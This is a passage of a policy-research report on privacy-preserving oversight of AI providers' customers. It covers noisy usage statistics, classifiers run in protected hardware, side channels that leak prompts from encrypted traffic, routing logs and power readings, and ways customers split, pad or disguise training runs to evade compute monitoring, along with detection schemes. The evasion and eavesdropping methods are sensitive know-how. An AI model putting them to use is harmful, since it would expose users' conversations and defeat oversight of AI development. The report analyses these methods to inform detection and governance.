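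Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the program that produces the statistic, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record. S is any set of possible results. The privacy parameter, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability of a result. At ε = 0 the record would make no difference, and the statistic would be useless. At ε = 0.5 a result can be at most about 1.65 times as likely with the record as without it, and at ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times. δ is a small allowance for cases that break this limit, and many methods set it to zero.

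Before publishing a count, a provider can add noise to it from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes larger values exponentially rarer. The scale of the noise is the most one record can change the count, divided by ε. If each end user counts once and ε is 0.5, the scale is 2, and the noise is within about 6 of zero 95% of the time.

If 5,000 end users have triggered a fraud classifier, the published figure will therefore almost always be between 4,994 and 5,006. The noise is negligible compared with the classifier's errors. But if the true count is 0 or 1, it is hard to tell which from the published figure. The figure has a 50% chance of being 1 or more if the true count is 1, and a 30% chance if the true count is 0. Someone who initially thought the two counts equally likely could never become more than about 62% sure of either after seeing the figure.

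The protection weakens with each release because the parameters of separate releases add up. If a provider published this count every week for a year, the parameters would total 26 for a person who appeared in every count. The limit on the probability ratio would then be about 200 billion, which offers no real protection. Monitoring is continuous, so the provider would have to publish rarely, add more noise each time, or accept a weaker guarantee.

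### Whose data should the noise hide?

The guarantee covers one record, which could be defined as a request, an end user or a customer. For a provider that sells to businesses, this definition largely determines whether the statistics can reveal harm.

Suppose 5,000 of one firm's end users have triggered the fraud classifier, compared with about 20 at each similar firm. If the provider protects individual end users, adding noise of scale 2 to the count hides whether any one person was flagged, but the firm's total still stands out. The provider can then ask the firm for an explanation without learning which users wrote what.

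The provider can protect a person across all their requests only if the firm labels its end users, and labeling is optional. Without labels, the provider can only protect each request separately, and the person's privacy guarantee weakens with each request they send. At ε = 0.5 per request, including one person's 20 requests could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000.

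To protect customer firms, the provider must publish a result that looks much the same whether or not any one firm is in the data. If one firm can change the total by 5,000, the noise needs a scale of 10,000. If that firm has 5,000 flagged users and all the others together have 3,000, noise of that size will hide the true total of 8,000.

The provider could instead count each firm at most once, for instance by counting the customers with more than 100 flagged end users. The noise then returns to a scale of 2. A true answer of 10 would usually be reported as between 4 and 16, which a regulator could roughly compare with later years, but nobody could tell from it which firms were involved. A better algorithm wouldn't change this, because the guarantee requires hiding each customer's presence. That may suit a public report on the whole industry, but a provider that wants to find and stop a harmful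 customer can't also hide that customer from itself.

### What Urania loses

Urania, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, produces descriptions like Clio's but adds a differential privacy guarantee. It sorts conversations into groups, adding noise when it chooses the groups' centres and when it counts the conversations in each group, and skips groups whose noisy count is too low. For each remaining group, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes the description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation.

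Liu and colleagues tested this on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the topics in a Clio-like system's descriptions also appeared in Urania's:

| Privacy setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Topics kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

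The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest of the four private settings to about 300 at the strictest. The researchers could not determine which topics disappeared. A harm that occurs in a handful of conversations would probably be among the first topics lost, because Urania skips small groups.

When language models compared the two kinds of description, they preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. A description can also be clear and concise even if the list omits most topics.

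Even the strictest setting gives a modest formal guarantee. Adding the parameters for group sizes and for building the keyword list brings its total to 5, so one conversation could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 150. That is the worst case, and protection in practice may be better. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at the much looser setting of 25. The attacker's confident guesses of an illness were right between 15% and 51% of the time, compared with 100% for Clio. At 50, they were right between 58% and 100% of the time.

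Urania protects each conversation individually, so a person with many conversations gets less protection. It also limits only what the published descriptions reveal, and the provider still holds the original conversations.

Google has since applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to make or edit images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?*, 2026). Losing rare topics does little damage to a study of popular trends. Researchers are also working on alternatives, such as *SHIP* (2026), which compares its method with Urania and others.

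### Running the classifier where the provider cannot look

All of these systems rely on the provider to keep its staff from reading the original conversations. Confidential computing could enforce this with hardware. The processor sets aside an area of memory that nobody, including the machine's administrators, can read or change from outside.

Customers also need to know which program is running inside, which they can check through attestation. When the program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs a report containing that fingerprint with a key held in the hardware. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. It sends the key that decrypts the prompts only if both checks pass.

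A provider could put a risk classifier in the protected area along with the model. The hardware would decrypt each request there, the model would answer it, and the classifier would label the exchange. The program would add one to the counter for that label and erase the text. At regular intervals, such as once a month, it would add noise to the counters and release them to the provider. Outside auditors could examine the code in advance, and customers could use attestation to check that the approved version was running.

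Providers can already run models this way with a moderate loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 on two kinds of protected hardware. On Intel processors, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 10% and increased the delay before each token by less than 20%. The slowdown rose to between 12% and 24% when the work was spread over two processors. On NVIDIA's H100 chips, throughput fell by 4% to 8%. These figures don't include the classifier's own computation. Homomorphic encryption, the cryptographic alternative, allows computation on data without decrypting it, but can be up to 10,000 times slower.

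Some designs save time by running only part of the model in the protected area. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke several of these designs without exploiting any hardware flaw.

Providers can already run a model in protected hardware, but running a classifier there that releases only noisy counts is still a proposal. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing would report individual alerts, not just totals. Individual alerts are more useful for enforcement but reveal more about the customer.

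Instead of trusting the provider's staff, customers of such a system would have to trust the chip maker to have designed the protection well and kept its signing keys safe. Timing and power draw must also not reveal too much about the protected computation. Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program is accurate or harmless, so someone has to examine the code and every update to it. The choice of categories matters just as much, because a provider that could add a category such as "mentions a merger between these two banks" might learn private content from a single count.

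The design also works better for hosted models than for rented chips, because customers who rent chips choose their own software. With rented chips, the provider would have to require the classifier in the contract and use attestation to check that the customer's program included it and sent all requests through it.

A provider that needs only a total across many customers can get it without seeing any one customer's figure. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee et al., 2025) describes a system that does this to help chip makers learn how people use their GPUs. Each user's machine encrypts its own performance counts and sends them to a server that has no key. The server can still add up the counts, because multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum of the originals. A second server, which the chip maker runs, decrypts only the totals. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, the average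 slowdown was 0.045%.

The researchers considered differential privacy but rejected it because the noise spoiled their detailed measurements. Their system's privacy depends on its two servers not colluding. The system measures chip performance rather than harm, but the same arithmetic could add up labels from a risk classifier. Participation would be voluntary, though, and a customer with something to hide could decline to join, or join and report zeros.

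## How much private information does metadata give away?

Researchers have worked out model designs, the subjects of conversations and sometimes whole sentences from data that contained none of these. Privacy therefore depends on what someone can infer from data as well as on what the data contains. Researchers who propose monitoring without reading content often assume that readings protect privacy if they contain no text. Rahman and Tajdari call their once-a-second chip readings "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because collecting them requires no access to a model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (design choices such as the number of layers). That is accurate about how the readings are collected, but it doesn't cover what someone could infer from them afterwards.

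### The size and timing of encrypted messages

A chatbot usually sends each word or group of words as the model produces it. Encryption makes the words unreadable but hardly changes their length. Anyone on the network between the chatbot and the user, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wi-fi, can therefore see the sizes of the messages and the pauses between them. Answers on the same subject tend to have similar wording, length and rhythm, so software trained on enough examples can recognise the subject from those sizes and pauses.

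In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the subject of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) then asked whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations on a chosen subject even when providers send several tokens at a time.

The two Microsoft researchers tested 28 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. They sent each model 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. Their classifiers used only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and the researchers tested them on 20 wordings kept out of training.

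The score measures how well a classifier finds the target conversations without false alarms, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, on one of Amazon's Nova models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target subject. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Their dataset is too small to establish this, and they advise caution. A classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would raise two or three false alarms for every target conversation, so even if it caught half of the target conversations, fewer than one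 in six alarms would be correct.

### What providers changed

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some other providers had declined or not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer, which hides the length of the tokens, and Mistral does something similar.

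On one model hosted by Microsoft, this padding reduced the classifier's score only slightly, from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time or adding fake messages reduced the score on an OpenAI model by a similar amount, but the fake messages also doubled or tripled the traffic.

Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), nevertheless describes the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical. That is plausible. One unpadded model scored 93.4% in the main test, but the researchers projected that an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations on it would be right in only 2.3% of alarms. However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper who watched the same person repeatedly would have more than one conversation to analyze.

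*SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and grouping have made the method of Weiss and colleagues ineffective, and that classifiers of this kind work best on prompts that resemble their training examples. That limitation applies to *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' software used encrypted traffic to identify which of ten models was answering (97.7% accuracy) and which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent (76.7%). But they ran the models themselves and used only 60 different prompts, and real users' prompts vary far more.

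Some techniques that speed up a model can reveal more, because they let it produce predictable words faster than surprising ones, so the timing of the answer depends on its wording. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes a study of four such techniques in which an observer tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. When the models were set to vary their answers little, the observer was right 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the technique, compared with 2% by guessing.

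A provider that hosts a model doesn't need any of this, because its software handles the text anyway. But if the firm behind the tenants' chatbot ran its own model on rented chips, the cloud company would carry the encrypted traffic between the chatbot and the tenants, which would put it in the same position as the eavesdropper. Providers also record token counts for billing, and McDonald and Bar Or cite work showing that even the total number of tokens in an answer can indicate which language a model is translating into.

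The classifier in *Whisper Leak* also produces a signal that a provider might want, because it can indicate risky use without anyone reading the text. It works only because the traffic reveals some of the content. A provider couldn't use it to tell a law student's question from a criminal's, and reading the text wouldn't show the difference either.

### Routing choices inside a model

Many large models are "mixtures of experts". They contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them to save computation. A log of the router's choices contains only the experts' ID numbers, so an engineer might reasonably treat it as performance data.

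In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to recover text from routing logs, which record the experts a model selects for each token. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and selects 4 of 32 experts in each. They trained a second model on routing logs for 100 million tokens of known text, then gave it logs for passages it had not seen. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler program that looked at one token at a time recovered 63.1%.

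The choice of experts can carry more than enough information to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits. Over 24 layers the maximum is 363 bits, but the layers' choices carry overlapping information, and the researchers put the practical limit at 206 bits. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

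The result is limited because the researchers assumed that the attacker already had the complete log for all 24 layers and could run the same kind of model to collect training examples. They also used passages of only 32 tokens. Still, they advise companies to protect routing logs as carefully as text, which seems right for anyone who stores these logs token by token.

Someone without the log may be able to reconstruct part of it. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a spying program on the same machine as a mixture-of-experts model. They report inferring patients' private details from healthcare prompts with 99.8% success and reconstructing 92.8% of the model's responses. On GPUs, the program needed access to detailed performance counters and had to share a software library with the model. Cloud companies can deny both to other customers, but could read the counters themselves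 because they control the machine. WAVE, the system for distinguishing kinds of inference, also relies on such counters.

Even hardware protection may not keep prompts and answers private. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a cloud operator whose customer runs a model under confidential computing on an Intel processor. The operator can see which parts of the protected memory the program uses, and from this the researchers reconstructed prompts and answers almost word for word. The attack works only if the operator knows the model's weights and the system skips inactive parts of the model to save time. A customer can prevent it by not skipping those parts, but the model then runs more slowly.

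### Power, heat and magnetic fields

Physical readings reveal a model's design most easily. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, 2021) recovered the detailed structure of neural networks with a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable. Xiao, Feng and colleagues recorded radio emissions from five consumer GPUs at up to 6 metres and estimated the networks' design settings with 94% accuracy.

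Some of this is possible without a sensor. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used power and temperature readings, taken about seven times a second, that NVIDIA's standard software supplies to ordinary users. It identified the model's family with over 89% accuracy on average and, in tests, always got the number of layers and similar settings right. All the models were ones it had learned to recognise, so an unfamiliar design would be harder. These settings are hyperparameters, which Rahman and Tajdari list among the things their method does not access, even though power and temperature are two of the nine readings it collects.

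NVIDIA replied that operators should turn off such readings for more sensitive uses, including confidential computing and GPUs divided among several customers. If clouds follow this advice completely, the hardware will reveal least about the type of work run by the customers with the strongest privacy protection.

Evidence that power readings reveal facts about end users is much weaker. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested a model that keeps a compressed memory of each conversation. Using an ordinary account on a shared GPU, they sent harmless text to the stored sessions of 60 invented people and read the whole chip's power draw every 20 milliseconds. How long the chip stayed busy depended slightly on the session's memory. From this they estimated each person's age with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years from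 always guessing the median age.

The gain is less than two years, and the account had to be able to send repeated requests to other people's sessions, which few services would allow. Fu and colleagues still recommend that cloud operators treat a shared chip's power readings as customer data. Hiding the readings from other customers has little downside, but treating them as customer data would also restrict how the provider uses them.

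Researchers have needed far more detailed readings to recover words. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, while it ran a small language model. Their software was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model was producing, but they had fixed the processor's speed and recorded thousands of examples of each word. A data-centre GPU serving many users at once would be a harder target.

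### Finer readings reveal more of everything

| Reading | Samples per second | What researchers inferred | Access they needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine standard chip readings | 1 | Whether the chip is training a model | Monitoring software on the machine |
| Power and temperature | 7 | Model family and design | An ordinary account on the same GPU |
| Power of the whole chip | 50 | Age of an end user, barely better than guessing | The same, plus repeated requests to that user's session |
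| Current in the power cable | 10 million | Training, inference or other work | A probe on the cable |
| Magnetic field at the processor | About 500 million | Individual words, on a very small computer | A probe against the processor |

These results come from different machines and tasks, so they show only a rough tendency. Sampling speed also isn't the only factor, since a routing log with a few dozen numbers per token reveals more text than ten million readings of electrical current per second have so far.

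Once-a-second readings are enough to recognise undisguised training. The main argument for finer readings is that they may catch training a customer has disguised. In Gargiulo and Kulp's fast recordings, most of the useful signal was in fluctuations slower than 20,000 a second, so a monitor that keeps ten million samples a second stores a lot of unnecessary data.

Coarse readings also reveal less. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that power figures averaged over a second can't resolve short bursts of text generation. Single words are therefore hard to recover from them, though repetition can bring out a faint signal, as the age experiment showed. A provider can reduce the exposure further by running the classifier on the machine, keeping its answer and deleting the readings.

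None of this helps the provider much in judging whether the work is harmful. A signal that could separate honest letters from fraudulent ones would have to reveal some of their meaning, so the provider would be inspecting content indirectly.

### When metadata is personal data or a trade secret

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, with no exception for metadata. Its examples include location data and online identifiers. A person is identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to have the means to single them out, given the cost and time involved.

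The same record can therefore be personal data for one company but not for another. In the *Breyer* case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a visitor's changing IP address could be personal data for a website that didn't know the visitor's name, because the website had a legal way to obtain the name with the internet provider's help. In 2025 the court ruled on comments that an EU banking authority had sent to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers. It held that such data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key to the codes, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR.

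The label "user 4821" in a request from the tenants' chatbot is personal data for the firm that knows which tenant it refers to. It may also be personal data for the provider, depending on what other information the provider holds. A power reading taken every second from a chip that serves thousands of people probably doesn't relate to any particular person.

Metadata can fall under stricter rules when it is used to infer sensitive facts. The GDPR prohibits using data that reveal someone's health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a listed exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this covers data that reveal such facts only indirectly, in a case where the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. If software labelled an identifiable person's encrypted conversation "cancer treatment" using only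 its timing, the label would very likely count as health data.

A provider that holds personal data needs a legal basis for using it. For abuse monitoring, this is often a "legitimate interest", which the provider has to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The provider must collect only the data required for its stated purpose, delete that data once it is no longer needed, and not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. The customer bears most of these duties when the provider handles end users' data purely on the customer's instructions, but if the provider uses the same records to score risk for its own purposes, it takes on the duties for that use.

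Sharing metadata between companies needs its own justification. US agencies recommend that companies compare records to find copying campaigns, but in the EU each company would need a legal basis for sharing any personal data in those records. Technical safeguards may also be missing. McDougall and colleagues point out that companies built systems such as Google-Wide Profiling to monitor their own machines, without privacy guarantees for data shared between organisations. The GDPR doesn't cover totals that nobody can trace to a person, which is a legal advantage of differential privacy.

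A separate 2016 EU directive protects trade secrets, which it defines as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A customer's model design would often qualify, and so might its hourly usage, from which a competitor could estimate sales or notice a product test. The directive doesn't stop a provider from measuring this usage for billing, but it prohibits using or disclosing the secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement or a contractual limit on its use. It allows disclosures that the law requires and those that reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, though a vague suspicion based on unusual traffic would be a poor basis for claiming the public interest exception.

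### Is a business's usage less sensitive than a person's?

There is a good case that metadata from business accounts gives away little private information about individuals. A business account may combine the requests of thousands of end users. For example, a monthly usage total for a chatbot that serves tenants reveals almost nothing about any one tenant. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and the provider needs much of the data anyway to charge for the service.

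Each line in a log of individual requests may correspond to one person asking a question at a particular moment. Someone who knew when a certain tenant was using the app could pick out the likely line. When a customer rents chips, its end users may connect directly to its server, so the cloud company's network records can contain their IP addresses. If the server runs an app for people with HIV, the connection alone suggests that the user has HIV.

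Metadata can also identify a customer's employees. Anthropic used request metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and the same kind of metadata could identify the staff of an innocent customer.

Some business accounts also belong to one person, such as a therapist who works alone and uses a model to write up notes. The account's monthly usage total reflects that person's working habits, and perhaps how many patients they saw. A provider could keep less detail on such accounts, but it would first have to identify them, and without end-user labels a busy therapist can look the same as a small firm.

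## Can customers hide by splitting or diluting their use?

Customers who know which figure triggers scrutiny can change that figure without changing the behaviour behind it. Some bank customers break a large cash deposit into small ones so that none reaches the amount the bank has to report. The rescinded US order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars* objected that such a specific threshold makes it easier for malicious actors to adjust their behaviour and avoid detection.

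A customer can keep a provider's figures low by splitting its use between accounts or providers, adding ordinary traffic to lower the harmful share, or moving the risky work to a system that nobody monitors. Providers can do something about split accounts and added traffic on their own, but they need help from other companies or from governments to deal with customers who use several providers or unmonitored systems.

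### Why providers need counts as well as rates

Suppose a classifier flags 200 of a customer's 10,000 monthly requests as likely fraud, a rate of 2%. If the customer adds 20,000 harmless requests, the rate falls to 0.67%, but the count of flagged requests stays at 200 and any fraud does the same harm. A provider that ranks customers only by rate would move this customer down its list.

A count has its own weakness, because the customer can spread the traffic over ten accounts and reduce the count at each to 20. The rate at each account would still be 2%. Padding therefore defeats a rate and splitting defeats a count, and a customer can do both:

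| Arrangement | Flagged requests per account | All requests per account | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One account | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
| One account with added traffic | 200 | 30,000 | 0.67% |
| Ten accounts | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Ten accounts with added traffic | 20 | 3,000 | 0.67% |

If a customer splits its use across ten accounts and pads each with harmless requests, neither figure stands out on any one account. The provider has to work out that the accounts belong together and add up their flags, as Anthropic did with networks of fraudulent accounts.

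A small customer has to pay for padding, but a large customer's honest users already provide it. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a customer with 30,000 of them will have about 30 false flags, so another 200 flags would be obvious. With 3 million harmless requests, there will be about 3,000 false flags, and another 200 would be easy to miss. The provider can address this by dividing the traffic before counting flags. For example, if the firm behind the tenants' chatbot labels its end users, the provider can count flags for each label, and someone who writes fake letters all day will stand out however many students ask about deposits.

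A user can also split a harmful project into tasks that look innocent and give each to a separate AI session. *Magnet* (2026) describes software that reads each session and marks which capabilities on an expert-written list the session touches on. These marks add up on the user's record, and harmless sessions don't remove them. But an honest user with varied work will also collect marks over time. The method assumes that the attacker doesn't spread the work over several accounts, and the paper leaves linking accounts by signals such as network addresses to future work.

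### Splitting a training run

Customers that train models can use compute structuring, which means splitting or reshaping computing work so that no single part reaches a regulatory threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three forms:

- **Sequential workloads.** The customer trains a model for a while, saves the partly trained weights and continues in a new job, perhaps at another provider. The technical work hardly changes, so this is the easiest form.
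- **Disaggregated workloads.** Several accounts or providers train copies of the model at the same time on different data, and the copies regularly exchange what they have learned.
- **Masking.** The customer makes training look like other work, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that it resembles inference.

For their proposed defence, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a training run for the most advanced models. They also assume that these providers can measure each job's size, duration and network traffic without reading code or data, know which customer runs each job, and report key facts about large jobs to each other or to a regulator, possibly under coded identifiers instead of names. Finally, they assume that developers want to finish training within about 18 months. A typical run takes about 100 days. Seferis and Fist would count the defence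 as a success if an evader needed three years or more, because the evader's model would be out of date by then.

The assumption about reporting is the furthest from current practice. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers report only partially, but they consider the main obstacle political, because the US, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

The assumption that there are few providers is also weaker for split runs. Fewer than ten providers may be able to host a whole frontier run, but more can host part of one, which is all that someone splitting a run needs.

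The detection method first has the provider measure, for each job, the total number of calculations it could perform, the number per second, and the speed at which its machines exchange data. The provider labels the job "training" if all three exceed set limits or the customer declares it as training, and "potentially training" if only one or two exceed them. The limit on total calculations is low so that the parts of a split run still count. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

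The software then looks at all of a customer's suspected training jobs together:

1. It adds up jobs that ran one after another.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It combines both kinds.
4. It marks the customer for inspection if any combination exceeds the legal threshold or a limit on calculations per second.

The speed limit catches customers who split a run into many short jobs, because the jobs together must still be fast enough to finish the run in a reasonable time. To prevent anyone from completing 10²⁶ calculations in under three years, the limit would have to be about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, roughly the top speed of 1,000 H100 chips.

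Seferis and Fist ran no experiments. They think detection is likely to be feasible because providers already collect most of the data and each form of structuring leaves something the method measures. Splitting a run into consecutive parts doesn't reduce the total computing, masking can only add activity, and parallel copies have to communicate.

The argument about sequences is convincing if someone can see all the parts and knows that one customer is behind them. But the method raises many false alarms, because it flags any sufficiently large work. If the firm behind the tenants' chatbot ran its own model on 500 H100s around the clock, those chips could perform 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold, in under eight months. The firm would then face an inspection without having trained anything. Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs, and reason that few companies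 are large enough to need inspecting. That is reasonable for a threshold of 10²⁶ but less so for lower ones.

The method can flag a large job without recognising it as training, so Rahman and Tajdari are only partly right to object that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Disguise becomes a serious problem when the provider tries to shorten its list by removing customers who only run inference, because that requires a classifier that still works on disguised training.

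### Training runs that communicate very little

The argument about parallel copies is weaker. In ordinary parallel training, the copies exchange data after every step, and each exchange is about as large as the model. Newer methods can cut this traffic by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist reply that the remaining traffic would still be large and would follow a regular rhythm. They add that researchers had shown this reduction only for models of up to 1 billion weights, using four servers with eight chips each.

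Since those experiments, start-ups have trained models with about 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). These models did worse on tests than others of similar size, but their developers mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer could lengthen the gap between synchronisations by several training steps to obscure the rhythm that Seferis and Fist hope to detect.

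Whether a provider would notice the traffic depends on what else the customer does. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If a copy sent an update of that size every 38 minutes, it would send about 7.6 terabytes a day, or less with compression. That much traffic would look odd from a customer that claims to run physics simulations, but not from a video company.

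Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if copies can train with almost no communication. One possibility is to train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. Developers had not tried this at the frontier when Seferis and Fist wrote. If it worked, the two think providers might need chips that can prove what they have computed.

Customers could exploit some gaps in monitoring without a new training method, according to a game-theoretic report published in June 2025 by RAND, a US research institute. As Ansari describes it, RAND calculated that the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ calculations to train, could in theory be split into 58 separate jobs of 10²² calculations each. The calculation did not test any provider's monitoring. A provider using Seferis and Fist's method could add up the jobs if one known customer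 ran them all, but not if 58 apparently unrelated companies did. The total is also below the limit of 10²⁴ calculations that Seferis and Fist suggest, so it would not by itself raise an alarm.

RAND's report also discusses signals that don't depend on a job's size. One is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply and add numbers, which helps to distinguish AI from other work and stays much the same if a customer splits the job. Another is the customer's identity and intentions. A provider can check these for small jobs as well as large ones, but would then have to check many more customers.

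*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns more generally that developers who dislike regulation may arrange their hardware to evade registration and monitoring.

### Random checks instead of thresholds

If providers scrutinize only jobs above a threshold, customers may avoid scrutiny by splitting a large job into parts that fall below it. Random checks don't have this weakness. Suppose a training run leaves 3,000 records, any one of which would expose it, and an inspector checks each record with a probability of 0.001. The chance of missing all of them is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching the run. Dividing the records between ten accounts or ten providers doesn't change that chance if inspectors still check every record at the same rate.

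Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proved a related result for a proposed system of chip inspections. Each chip's built-in software would save a snapshot of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to prove which training run had produced each snapshot. The chance of catching a forbidden run is:

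P = 1 − (1 − u × (1 − e^(−f × t)))^s

Here *u* is the share of the owner's chips used for the run, *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, *t* is the number of days each chip spends on the run, and *s* is the number of chips inspected. The part in the inner brackets is the chance that a chip used for the run holds at least one snapshot of the run.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips that each save a snapshot every ten days on average, and inspectors examine 300 of the chips at random. The inspectors have a 94% chance of catching a run that uses 1,000 chips for 30 days. If the owner spreads the same work over 3,000 chips for 10 days, the chance rises to 99.7%. Both runs leave about 3,000 snapshots, but the shorter one leaves them on about 1,900 chips instead of 950, so inspectors are more likely to pick a chip that has one. Using more chips for less time can never lower the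 chance of detection, according to Shavit's theorem.

Using fewer chips for longer only slightly helps the owner avoid detection. Each inspection is less likely to include one of the chips, but the longer run goes through more inspections. In Shavit's calculations, this strategy reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%, even when the run took 100 times as long.

Cloud providers can't get the same guarantee from the records they hold now. Shavit's system needs special software on the chips, physical inspections and a register of who owns which chip. In that system, a single snapshot can also prove a violation, which one ordinary invoice out of 3,000 can't do. If the evidence appears only when someone adds the records together, splitting them between providers helps the customer hide.

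The 95% figure also assumes that the checks are independent, but a disguise that fools a classifier once may fool it every time. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. A full day of observation caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, so repetition helped, but a day of independent observations would have caught practically all of them.

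Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, making the run harder to find by inspecting only one owner's chips. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had one owner. With 10 million chips in the world, a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ calculations within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit estimates that this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

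### What providers could learn by comparing records

If a customer uses 30% of a regulatory threshold at one provider, nobody has a reason to act. If it uses 30% at each of four providers, it has used 120%, but only someone with all four figures can know that. Ansari reports that *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested warnings at set fractions of a threshold. Such warnings would be much more useful if providers could combine them.

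In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that cloud providers report each large customer's total computing to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. Providers would calculate the total from billing and usage records and check it against billed chip-hours. The reports would support possible limits on how much computing foreign clouds with US chips may sell to certain customers. Avellar and Grunewald expect the audits would also need a platform for sharing information, because customers could spread their work over several clouds.

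Their model is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets US banks tell each other about suspected money laundering without becoming liable for the disclosure. Banks can then spot patterns across accounts at several banks.

A combined total still doesn't show that a customer trained one model, since a large company may have unrelated projects on four clouds. Providers could look for a connection by comparing how much data the jobs sent, when, and to which network addresses. Kryś and colleagues think this might reveal parallel training but would be difficult unless providers share information.

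Sharing information would also help against misuse of hosted models. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends a US centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and the government would exchange incident reports and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The US government's AI Action Plan already calls for such a centre, but *AI Integrity* says the plan covers critical industries that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop the most advanced models.

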